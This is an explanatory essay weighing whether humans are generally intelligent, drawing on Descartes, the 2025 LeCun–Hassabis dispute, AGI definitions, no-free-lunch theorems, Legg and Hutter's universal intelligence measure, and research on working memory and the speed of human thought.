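# Are humans generally intelligent? The case from the limits of individual minds and the case from what civilisation has achieved

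## What does it mean to call humans generally intelligent?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in a very wide range of domains, including domains for which a mind has no built-in skill. Most people who use the phrase take humans as the obvious example. Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree. They think the human mind is specialised, good at the problems our ancestors faced and badly placed to notice what it cannot do. One argument against human generality starts from how little a single mind can hold and work out, while the opposing argument starts from how much humanity has come to know and build.

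Descartes stated an early version of the confident view in *A Discourse on Method* (1637). Geometers reach their hardest theorems through long chains of easy steps, which led him to imagine that all things "to the knowledge of which man is competent" are connected in the same way. He thought nothing was "so far removed from us as to be beyond our reach", provided that we accept nothing false and keep the steps in order. In Part V, he argued that reason distinguishes people from machines. A machine might do many things as well as any human, or better, but its failures at other things would reveal that it was a machine. Its organs need a particular arrangement for each action, while "reason is an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion". He also proposed a test by conversation and expected even people of the lowest intellect to pass it, so he attributed this universal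 instrument to everyone.

Descartes's test for machines also applies to people, who do some things superbly and fail at others. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, made roughly this point on a podcast. He said that computers beat humans at chess and many animals beat humans at other tasks. In his view, "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many that we cannot imagine (Fast Company, 2025). Descartes's phrase about what "man is competent" to know is open to the same objection. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported.

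### Humans as the yardstick

Two AI researchers disagree about human nature because researchers in their field measure progress against people. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave a 50 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive within the decade. Researchers usually use humans as the standard for what would count as AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It uses humans as its reference point because they are "the only existing example of general intelligence". To make the definition measurable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The test covers ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the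 score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly because it names its comparison group precisely, as the well-educated adult and the population norms behind the tests. That precision is useful for measuring machines, but it doesn't help settle whether humans are general. Psychologists wrote these tests to tell people apart, so a proficient adult passes more or less by construction, and a kind of problem that every human fails was unlikely to be included.

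Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a bolder argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and conclude that current language models have it. They require breadth across domains and depth within them. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, says they do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mechanism or superhuman performance. Chen stated the conclusion to her conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

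Much depends on that "insofar", but Chen and his co-authors give it only a few lines, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quoted in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They assume that humans have general intelligence, and think Alan Turing would have assumed so too. They call the denial that humans have it "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Easwaran was unsure whether they were right about Turing. Turing had an exact notion of universality for computation, in which a universal machine can do whatever any other machine does once it has a description of that machine. But the universal machine is generally slower, and speed is plausibly part of what makes behaviour intelligent, so the notion may not apply to intelligence. It also seems odd to call the denial disconnected from AI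 discourse, since LeCun had issued it two months earlier and the head of a leading laboratory had answered him in public.

### Four things "general" can mean

Much of the quarrel comes from the word itself, which has at least four senses.

On one definition, a mind is generally intelligent if it does well in every computable environment, meaning any situation whose rules a computer program could produce. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence formalises this idea. Everyone in the dispute agrees that no human meets this standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no finite entity could achieve every possible goal in every possible environment. GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, a wiki entry from the rationality forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose you pick a long random string and publish its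 cryptographic hash, a short code computed from it. You can name the string, but if the hash is secure, no other mind that fits inside the physical universe can work it out. Hassabis and Elon Musk accuse LeCun of confusing general intelligence with this universal kind.

On one definition, general intelligence is *the ability to learn any domain, given time*. Someone who cannot read Mandarin is no less generally intelligent, so long as they could learn to. Descartes's claim about what lies within reach fits this definition, as does the physicist David Deutsch's claim that humans can understand anything that can be explained. But the definition doesn't specify whether the time allowed is an afternoon, a lifetime or a million years, or whether the learner has a pencil, a teacher and a library. The claim that humans have this ability is also hard to refute, because a domain that nobody has mastered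 so far may only need longer.

GreaterWrong's entry calls humans generally intelligent in the sense that they can solve a far wider range of problems than other animals can. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver with an instinct for building dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The entry grants that humans are "not perfectly general", since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively a much easier problem. Still, humans worked out special relativity with no inborn talent for it, and chimpanzees did not. The evidence for this claim is strong partly because the claim is modest. It could be true even if both species can solve only a small fraction of all possible problems.

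Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for a statistical pattern in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman found this pattern. In an example of his that GreaterWrong's entry uses, students' French and English scores correlated at 0.67, so either score accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in the other (0.67 squared; the entry mistakenly gives 67 per cent). Spearman inferred a common factor, *g*, which correlated with the French score at 0.88.

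*g* cannot settle whether humans are generally intelligent, because it measures only differences between people. Write a person's score on a test as a + λg + e, where a is the average score on that test, g is how far the person stands above or below the average on the common factor, λ is how much the test depends on that factor, and e is everything else. If each test's e is unrelated to g and to the e of other tests, and all scores share a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs, and the averages drop out. But any ability that all humans share is part of those averages, so a study of correlations cannot detect it. If everyone had exactly Descartes's mind, *g* would vanish because there would be no differences to measure, even though everyone would be as good at geometry as he was.

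A test can measure differences in an ability without explaining how the ability works. GreaterWrong's entry gives the example of measuring how well many pigeons fly and extracting a "Fly-Q", which would not explain what keeps a pigeon in the air. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly compares *g* to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that does not explain how cars move. He defends *g* as a statistic but finds most accounts of AGI "circular" or "mystical". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that when Pinker denied that "superintelligence" was a coherent idea, Sarah Constantin cited Pinker's own defence of *g* against him. Constantin has a point, because someone who accepts a general scale of intelligence among people cannot dismiss all talk of general ability. However, that scale was built on one species, and extending it to other minds takes a further argument.

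According to *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence mostly without referring to the literature on human testing. When they do draw on that literature, they bring in *g* as well. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), for example, sets out the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base.

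### How general, and which humans?

Of these senses, only the universal ideal has an obvious cut-off. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who take this point furthest, treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both and no agreed way to sort or weigh them, so a mind might score 3.56 on one model and very differently on an equally plausible one. On this view, intelligence has a massive number of dimensions, and "general" is always relative to some chosen range. Human plans fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and nobody can sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their head.

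Comparisons between minds can still be meaningful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When nearly every way of weighting the dimensions ranks two minds in the same order, that ranking holds even if no single weighting is correct. Their view is therefore a stronger objection to exact levels of intelligence, and to sharp lines between "narrow" and "general", than to the claim that humans have a wider range of abilities than chimpanzees.

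The choice of tasks also matters. The philosopher Daniel Story complained on Daily Nous that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismiss bodily skills as an "anthropocentric bias". *Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to the same comment, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to whether a machine has it can be both yes and no.

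The claim that humans are generally intelligent may be about one ordinary person, the ablest people, or the species. Descartes meant each person. Hendrycks and colleagues mean one well-educated individual and expressly exclude an aggregate of everybody's knowledge, although they add that full marks would describe someone "highly proficient" in all ten abilities, which is more than a degree guarantees. Chen and colleagues also speak of individuals, but the "expert" tier of their evidence includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, which very few individuals could produce. They don't think this is unfair to people, because we credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Inferring general intelligence in individuals from that of the species is riskier, since every domain may have someone who can learn it even if no one can learn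 them all.

### The two arguments

The argument from bounded cognition runs as follows.

1. A mind is generally intelligent only if it has no severe limits or blind spots. **(Disputed)**
2. Every individual human mind has severe limits, and probably blind spots that it cannot detect.
3. Therefore no individual human mind is generally intelligent.

Hardly anyone denies that human minds have severe limits. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list a tiny working memory, slow arithmetic and trouble with abstract logic, but they don't take these as proof against general intelligence, because every intelligent system has gaps somewhere. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. The dispute is over how much a mind can miss and still count as generally intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder,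 LeCun and colleagues, makes a stronger case than a list of failures would, because it argues from how much humans miss. The Decoder quotes the explanation for why we don't notice: "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". If that is right, feeling general is no evidence that we are. Introspection also can't show how large the blind spots are.

The argument from achievement relies on success in the world, which is harder to wave away than a feeling.

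1. Humans have succeeded in many domains, from special relativity to space probes, for which evolution gave them no specific skill.
2. The best explanation of this success is a general ability in human minds to learn and solve problems. **(Disputed)**
3. Therefore humans are generally intelligent.

GreaterWrong's entry supports the disputed premise by pointing out that many skills improved together. Humans outdo chimpanzees at sailing ships, smithing and fighting with spears, though evolution did not prepare them for each trade separately. Presumably the trades share some underlying mental work, such as planning in stages or correcting a movement as it happens, and human brains do that work better. This is a decent argument for a common cause, but it does not show that the cause lies in individual brains. People also learn these trades from one another, and a species that shares what it learns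 would improve at all of them at once. The list of achievements may also be biased, because humans draw it up and can only include domains in which they made progress.

Goldfeder and colleagues claim that humans adapt superbly only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Developing special relativity is hard to count as one of those tasks. If we define the range broadly enough to include it, the claim that humans are specialists has very little content.

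The two conclusions are compatible if they use "general" in different senses. A mind can be unable to solve most possible problems and still learn far more than any other animal can, so LeCun and Hassabis are partly talking past each other. But they do disagree about how far human learning reaches beyond what evolution prepared it for.

| Position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Reason is a universal instrument, and nothing is beyond its reach | Descartes |
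| Humans are the standard example of general intelligence | Hendrycks and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Humans are very general without being universal | Hassabis; GreaterWrong's entry |
| Human generality is an illusion, and humans are adaptable specialists | LeCun; Goldfeder and colleagues |
| Generality comes in degrees along many dimensions, with no threshold | Chilson and Schwitzgebel |
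| Most accounts of artificial general intelligence are circular or mystical | Pinker |

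## Can any finite mind be general?

Everyone in the dispute accepts that humans lack universal intelligence, but some critics argue that human minds can handle almost none of the problems that exist. They base this on a theorem about search, a count of possible functions and the limits of physical memory. The mathematics is right, but much of it applies to every possible mind, so it is an odd objection to raise against humans in particular.

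### Averaging over all problems

The best-known result is the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that look for the best point in a finite set. A problem f assigns a cost to every point. An algorithm looks at one point, learns its cost, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next. Let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that algorithm a, after looking at m different points of problem f, has seen the list of costs d. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms

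$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over all possible problems. They judge a search only by the costs it turns up, and ignore how long it takes on a clock, so any two algorithms have the same average score. The reason is simple. If every problem is possible, the costs you have seen tell you nothing about the next point. For every problem in which that point is cheap, there is another that agrees with everything so far and in which it is expensive. Someone looking for the top of a hill will do just as well, on average, by walking downhill.

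Prediction works the same way. For example, a rule might guess the third digit of a three-digit binary sequence from the first two. There are eight such sequences, and each of the four possible openings begins two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Whatever the rule guesses for an opening, it is right for one of the two sequences, so every rule is right for four of the eight.

| Sequence | Repeat the last digit | Switch the last digit | Continue the pattern |
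|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | right |
| 001 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 010 | wrong | right | right |
| 011 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right | right |
| 110 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 111 | right | wrong | right |

"Continue the pattern" means guessing that the third digit will match the first two if they are the same, and will switch back if they differ. This rule is no better than tossing a coin if all eight three-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally common, but it is always right if only 000, 010, 101 and 111 occur.

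The no-free-lunch theorem depends on counting every problem equally. Wolpert and Macready wrote that an algorithm's performance depends on how well "aligned" it is with the problems it actually meets. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states that when every problem in a chosen set counts equally, all search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the costs among the points of any problem in it always yields another problem in the set. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Every order of opening the boxes takes two tries on average. If the coin is never in the first box, the set is no longer closed, and anyone who starts with that box wastes a try.

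If the equal average applied to our situation, it would undermine far more than human generality. Researchers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data it has not yet seen and keeping the best. Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, a summary of a later paper by Wolpert, reports that keeping the worst one works equally well unless we assume something about which problems occur. The reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems* describes Wolpert's result as a formal version of David Hume's doubt about induction, which is whether past experience gives us any reason to expect the future to resemble it. A person who accepts the equal average as a description of our situation has no reason to think that bread will go on being nourishing.

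In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv use the theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task. They also argue that a learner that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But the theorem gives specialists no advantage, since averaged over all problems they do no better than generalists. And the energy argument assumes that each task needs its own effort, when someone who has learned arithmetic can use it in both carpentry and navigation. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help if the tasks share structure, though they warn that it can hurt if the tasks compete. How much performance a finite mind loses by being broad therefore depends on how much the world's tasks have in common.

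### Giving simple environments more weight

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence also covers every computable environment, but it does not count them equally. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define the intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The terms are as follows.

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
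- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and E is the set of all computable environments.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1, so that no environment can swamp the others by paying lavishly.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen universal computer, which they call the reference machine.

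The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program, so one 10-bit environment counts as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits. With these unequal weights, agents no longer all get the same average score, as they do in the no-free-lunch theorem. An agent that exploits simple regularities will score higher than one that ignores them, so it makes sense to call one finite mind more general than another.

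Critics object to how steep the weighting is. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the "very high weight" on the simplest problems, and *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less decide the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter call their measure free of subjective criteria and "in no way anthropocentric", but they admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They can guarantee the weights only up to a constant factor. If translating programs from one machine to another takes 100 extra bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of $2^{100}$, enough to move it in or out of the group that decides the score. Legg and Hutter found that the order of some very simple agents did not depend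 much on which natural machine they picked, but nobody has shown this for a comparison between, say, a human and an octopus.

Nobody has worked out a human's score either. No program can compute K in general, so Legg and Hutter accept that their definition is not yet a usable test. It's hard even to guess whether people would do well. The heavy weight on short programs seems to favour us, but a short program's output can be very hard to predict. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, which look patternless to anyone who doesn't recognise them.

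Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure as "not feasible" because no finite system could be strong in so many environments. Their objection would be fair if the measure set a pass mark, but it only ranks agents, and a finite agent can hold any rank below the top.

### Counting functions

The counting argument does not depend on averages. A yes-or-no question about 60 binary inputs, such as switches that are each on or off, has to be answered for $2^{60}$ possible settings, and an arbitrary function can give either answer for each one. Writing down such a function takes a table of $2^{60}$ bits, about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. The brain has some hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and common estimates of its storage, at a few bits per synapse, come to less than $10^{15}$ bits. Even an estimate of a petabyte, or $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits, is less than a hundredth of the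 table's size.

Because of this shortage, a brain could only ever compute a tiny fraction of the $2^{2^{60}}$ possible functions of the 60 inputs. A device with S bits of storage has at most $2^S$ states, and in each state it computes at most one of these functions. Each bit by which the storage falls short of the table halves the share of functions the device could compute, and the brain is short by about $10^{18}$ bits.

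LeCun gave a version of this argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He treated the optic nerve as a million fibres, each on or off, and argued that the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny sliver" of the possible yes-or-no functions of those inputs. He concluded that "we are ridiculously specialized". He put the number of functions at two to the power of a million, but that is the number of possible inputs. The number of functions is $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$, so the fraction the cortex can compute is much smaller than his figure implies.

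But the same counting argument applies to every physical device. With 300 inputs, the table has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ rows, while the observable universe has around $10^{80}$ atoms, so no computer, brain or alien could store it. LeCun may accept this, since he thinks that nothing is generally intelligent. In that case, calling humans specialised doesn't distinguish them from any other thinker.

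Nearly all the functions we miss are also noise. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its full table. The rest have no pattern to understand, so a mind could only memorise their answers. The brain's small storage does not prevent it from computing functions that follow a rule. Anyone can lay out 60 coins and find out in a minute whether more than half show heads, without memorising the answer for every possible arrangement.

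LeCun gives better examples in the same interview. In one, he imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. He is sure that the child would never see as well as other children, because neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart. This would be a limit on humans in particular, because undoing the scramble takes only a list of where each fibre belongs. That list is about 18 million bits, which a cheap phone could store hundreds of times over. So if LeCun is right, the visual cortex cannot learn a mapping that a small machine could easily store. But this remains a thought experiment, and his claim about the outcome is a prediction.

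LeCun's other example is heat. We describe a gas with very few bits, by its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat the unknown motion of its molecules as heat. He suggests that those motions could have some strong structure that we are "not wired to perceive" but that a differently wired mind might see. Such a blind spot would matter, because there would be something to find. But nobody has found such a structure in an ordinary gas, so for now the example shows only that this kind of blind spot is possible.

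### Are brains general in the Turing-machine sense?

LeCun started the December 2025 dispute in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) by saying that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers specialised. Hassabis replied on X later that month, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes much of his reply. He accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning. But he argued that, in principle, a general architecture can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines". Musk replied "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With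 Meta's Yann LeCun*.

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues replied that they had not confused universal intelligence with the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They deny that humans have either. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. Even if brains are, they say, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

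Hassabis has the better case on Turing-completeness itself, provided the person has something to write on. A universal Turing machine only reads a symbol, looks up what to do in a small table, writes a symbol and moves along its tape. A patient person can do this with pencil and paper. A brain without paper has a finite number of states, so it is not strictly Turing-complete, but the same is true of any laptop.

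Some very simple systems can run every program, including the grid of cells in John Conway's Game of Life, and nobody thinks they are intelligent. A system that can run every program may have no way of finding the one it needs. Hassabis wrote about *learning* anything computable, which is a much stronger claim, and if we read it literally it is false for any learner that is itself a computer program. For any program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence, we can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. If brains are approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis says, they have the same weakness. A teacher could give the learner the second program, but the learner would then be following instructions instead of working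 out the sequence from data.

Time is also a serious constraint. A person who carries out one step a second would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which an ordinary processor completes in about a second. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a person doesn't have, in any ordinary sense, an ability that takes a thousand lifetimes to use. But their claim that humans can do only a sliver of possible tasks repeats the counting argument, and no finite mind could meet that standard. A pencil and endless patience are nearly enough to meet Hassabis's. The ability to follow any explicit procedure still matters, since no chimpanzee has shown it, and David Deutsch bases his claim about human understanding partly on the universality of computation.

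### Predicting a random machine

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI risk, proposed a more concrete test: asking a person to predict what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine will do. He expected us to be "pretty hopeless" at this, and concluded that humans are very far from being general intelligences. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power can predict the behaviour of random Turing machines. Even with more computing power, any candidate, human or not, would fail on some machines, because Turing proved that no program can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever stop.

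Armstrong accepted that humans are extremely successful, but he did not think this showed that they are highly general. He thought that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way". This is a difficulty for the argument from achievement, because humans might have gone to the Moon with only a little more general ability than other animals have.

He also thought the no-free-lunch theorems "uninteresting" for this purpose, because a mind that did well in most environments would be enough. But he worried that breadth might be very hard to achieve. He imagined minds with scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and defined a mind's power as the product of the three. Minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) would have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. If all three were equally hard to build, the most lopsided would give the most power for the same effort,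 even though multiplying the scores penalises weakness in any one area.

The numbers are made up, and the argument depends on whether real minds face such trade-offs. The commenter pointed out that people can specialise in hundreds or thousands of trades, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a dedicated mind. This suggests that real minds don't face such trade-offs. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide here and noted that human society took a long time to reach its present power by building on the past. Armstrong thereby conceded that people can learn these trades, but raised the question of how much of the credit belongs to their predecessors.

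### An order of generality

François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". The essay also argued that much of human intelligence lies in civilisation. Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and its use "not a promising sign". Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), where he compared four ways of predicting a sequence of coin flips.

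The narrowest predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, independently on each flip, no predictor can do better. If the true figure is 7 per cent, the predictor still gives 0.73, no matter how many times the coin is flipped.

Laplace's rule of succession learns the figure from the flips. It starts from the assumption that every bias θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

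$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{M+1}(1-\theta)^N \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{M}(1-\theta)^N \, d\theta} = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads 5/6 and tails 1/6. A typical run of 200 flips of the 73 per cent coin has 146 heads, after which the rule gives heads 147/202, or about 0.728. A typical run with the 7 per cent coin has 14 heads, and the rule gives 15/202, or about 0.074. The rule does only slightly worse on the first coin and much better on the second.

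A human notices patterns in the order of the flips. If the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT continues, a person soon becomes nearly certain of each next flip, while the probability of heads under Laplace's rule settles towards 1/3 for every flip.

Solomonoff induction, at the top, is an ideal method that considers every computable way of generating the sequence. It gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, much as Legg and Hutter do for environments, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the flips well. It eventually learns any pattern that a short enough program can produce. No physical device could run it, because it isn't computable.

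The table shows how often each predictor is right in the long run if it always bets on the side it thinks likelier.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTT repeating | Any short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.73 rule | 73% | 7% | 33% | rarely suited |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | learns only the frequency |
| A careful person | about 73% | about 93% | nearly 100% | learns some |
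| Solomonoff induction | 73% | 93% | nearly 100% | learns all |

In a world where every sequence is equally likely, all four would be right half the time, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Yudkowsky adds that none need do much worse there than someone who always says 50–50. Laplace's rule, for instance, soon settles close to 1/2 on a fair coin. Broad learning therefore does little harm even in a world where it is useless.

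This answers Chollet's use of the theorem by showing that one predictor can be more general than another, relative to worlds with patterns, without using human abilities as the standard. By 2019 Chollet was describing human intelligence as general "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call that phrase a contradiction in terms, but it isn't one, because something can be general without covering everything, as a general store is.

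Yudkowsky's order depends on the assumption that simple regularities exist and continue. He acknowledges this, writing that we can walk on the Moon because induction still works there, and that people would stop functioning if you moved them to a universe where the future had no compact relation to the past. As Hume pointed out, we can't prove this assumption from experience without relying on it. But LeCun can't consistently reject it, because he thinks of intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions, as The Decoder reports, and that would be pointless in a world without patterns.

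The place of humans in the order is less secure. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two easy patterns and reports no measurements. A person keeping a rough count in their head would estimate a coin's bias less accurately than Laplace's rule does, so humans are more general than the rule without being better at everything. The gap between people and Solomonoff induction could also be vast, so humans could have many blind spots even if Yudkowsky's order is right. If LeCun's gas contains a simple hidden structure, Solomonoff induction would find it given enough data, while we might never suspect it was there.

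Yudkowsky also considers whether parts of the brain are narrower than the whole. Chollet had asked whether a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky thinks the motor cortex, which controls movement, might be like the fixed rule and unable to learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That formula also gives a starting estimate of 73/100, or 0.73, but the estimate changes with new flips. He says such a learner could learn a true rate of 0.07 after another thousand flips. This is a little optimistic, because its estimate would typically have fallen only to 0.13 by then, and it would need about 6,500 flips in all to get within 0.01 of the true rate.

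Either way, he expects people at a console to learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate practice, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. The same reply works for the scrambled optic nerve. A child's visual cortex might never sort out the fibres, but an adult with a recording of the signals could work out which fibres lie close together by checking which tend to fire at the same time. They would need a computer or an enormous supply of paper, because nobody can keep track of a million fibres in their head.

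## How narrow is one unaided human mind?

Most people have trouble keeping track of more than about four unrelated things. Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once. In 1956 George Miller estimated its limit at about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything the person already knows as a unit, such as a word or a famous date. Cowan (2001, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*) argued from a wide range of experiments that the limit is three to five chunks, and that Miller had offered seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device.

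People can remember more than four items by repeating them silently or joining them into larger groups, so experimenters try to prevent both. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study in which Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words and then kept them from rehearsing. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a learned pair. The number also varies with the material, so four is a fair summary of messy results rather than a constant. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall around eight digits or nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

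People may forget the links between items before they forget the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one word picked at random. They made more errors as the lists grew, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

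Reasoning consists largely of relating things to one another, so a limit on links should show up there too. Halford, Baker and colleagues tested this with statistical interactions in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). If a drug helps men more than women, sex and treatment interact. If that difference is larger among the young, the interaction is three-way, and so on. You can't judge such a pattern one variable at a time. Participants had to interpret graphs of these interactions. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. They were academics used to reading this kind of data, according to a summary quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result.

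In 2005 the University of Queensland, where Halford worked, reported that the participants' confidence fell along with their performance. The study is therefore a poor example of LeCun's blind spots, because people could tell that the problems were too hard for them. Halford's team expected worse outcomes in the workplace, where an overloaded person may quietly switch to a simpler version of the problem and get it wrong.

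Practice can change these numbers a great deal. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a memory skill*, trained one student of average memory for more than 230 hours over more than a year and a half. He heard random digits at one per second and repeated them back. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. His span rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had taught himself to hear groups of three or four digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile.

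When the experimenters switched to random consonants, his span was about six. His groups had also stayed at three or four digits throughout, so Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that his working memory had not grown. He had learned a fast way of filing digits in long-term memory. His skill was extremely narrow, as those who think humans are specialists would expect. But humans did not evolve to memorise digits, and he invented the code himself from something he happened to know. Another student with 230 hours could presumably invent one for consonants.

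### Ten bits a second

Another estimate of the mind's limits concerns its speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. Their method is to ask how many different things a person could have done in the time available, counting only differences that matter to the task. If there are N equally likely possibilities and the person takes t seconds, the rate is

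$$\frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in any of 52! orders, or about $2^{226}$, so memorising the order means taking in about 226 bits. Most letters in English text are easy to guess from the ones before, so each character carries only about one bit, by Zheng and Meister's count.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 10 bits (10 characters) | 1 second | 10 |
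| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Apart from typing, these are record or near-record performances. The light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the rate at which a person acts on information.

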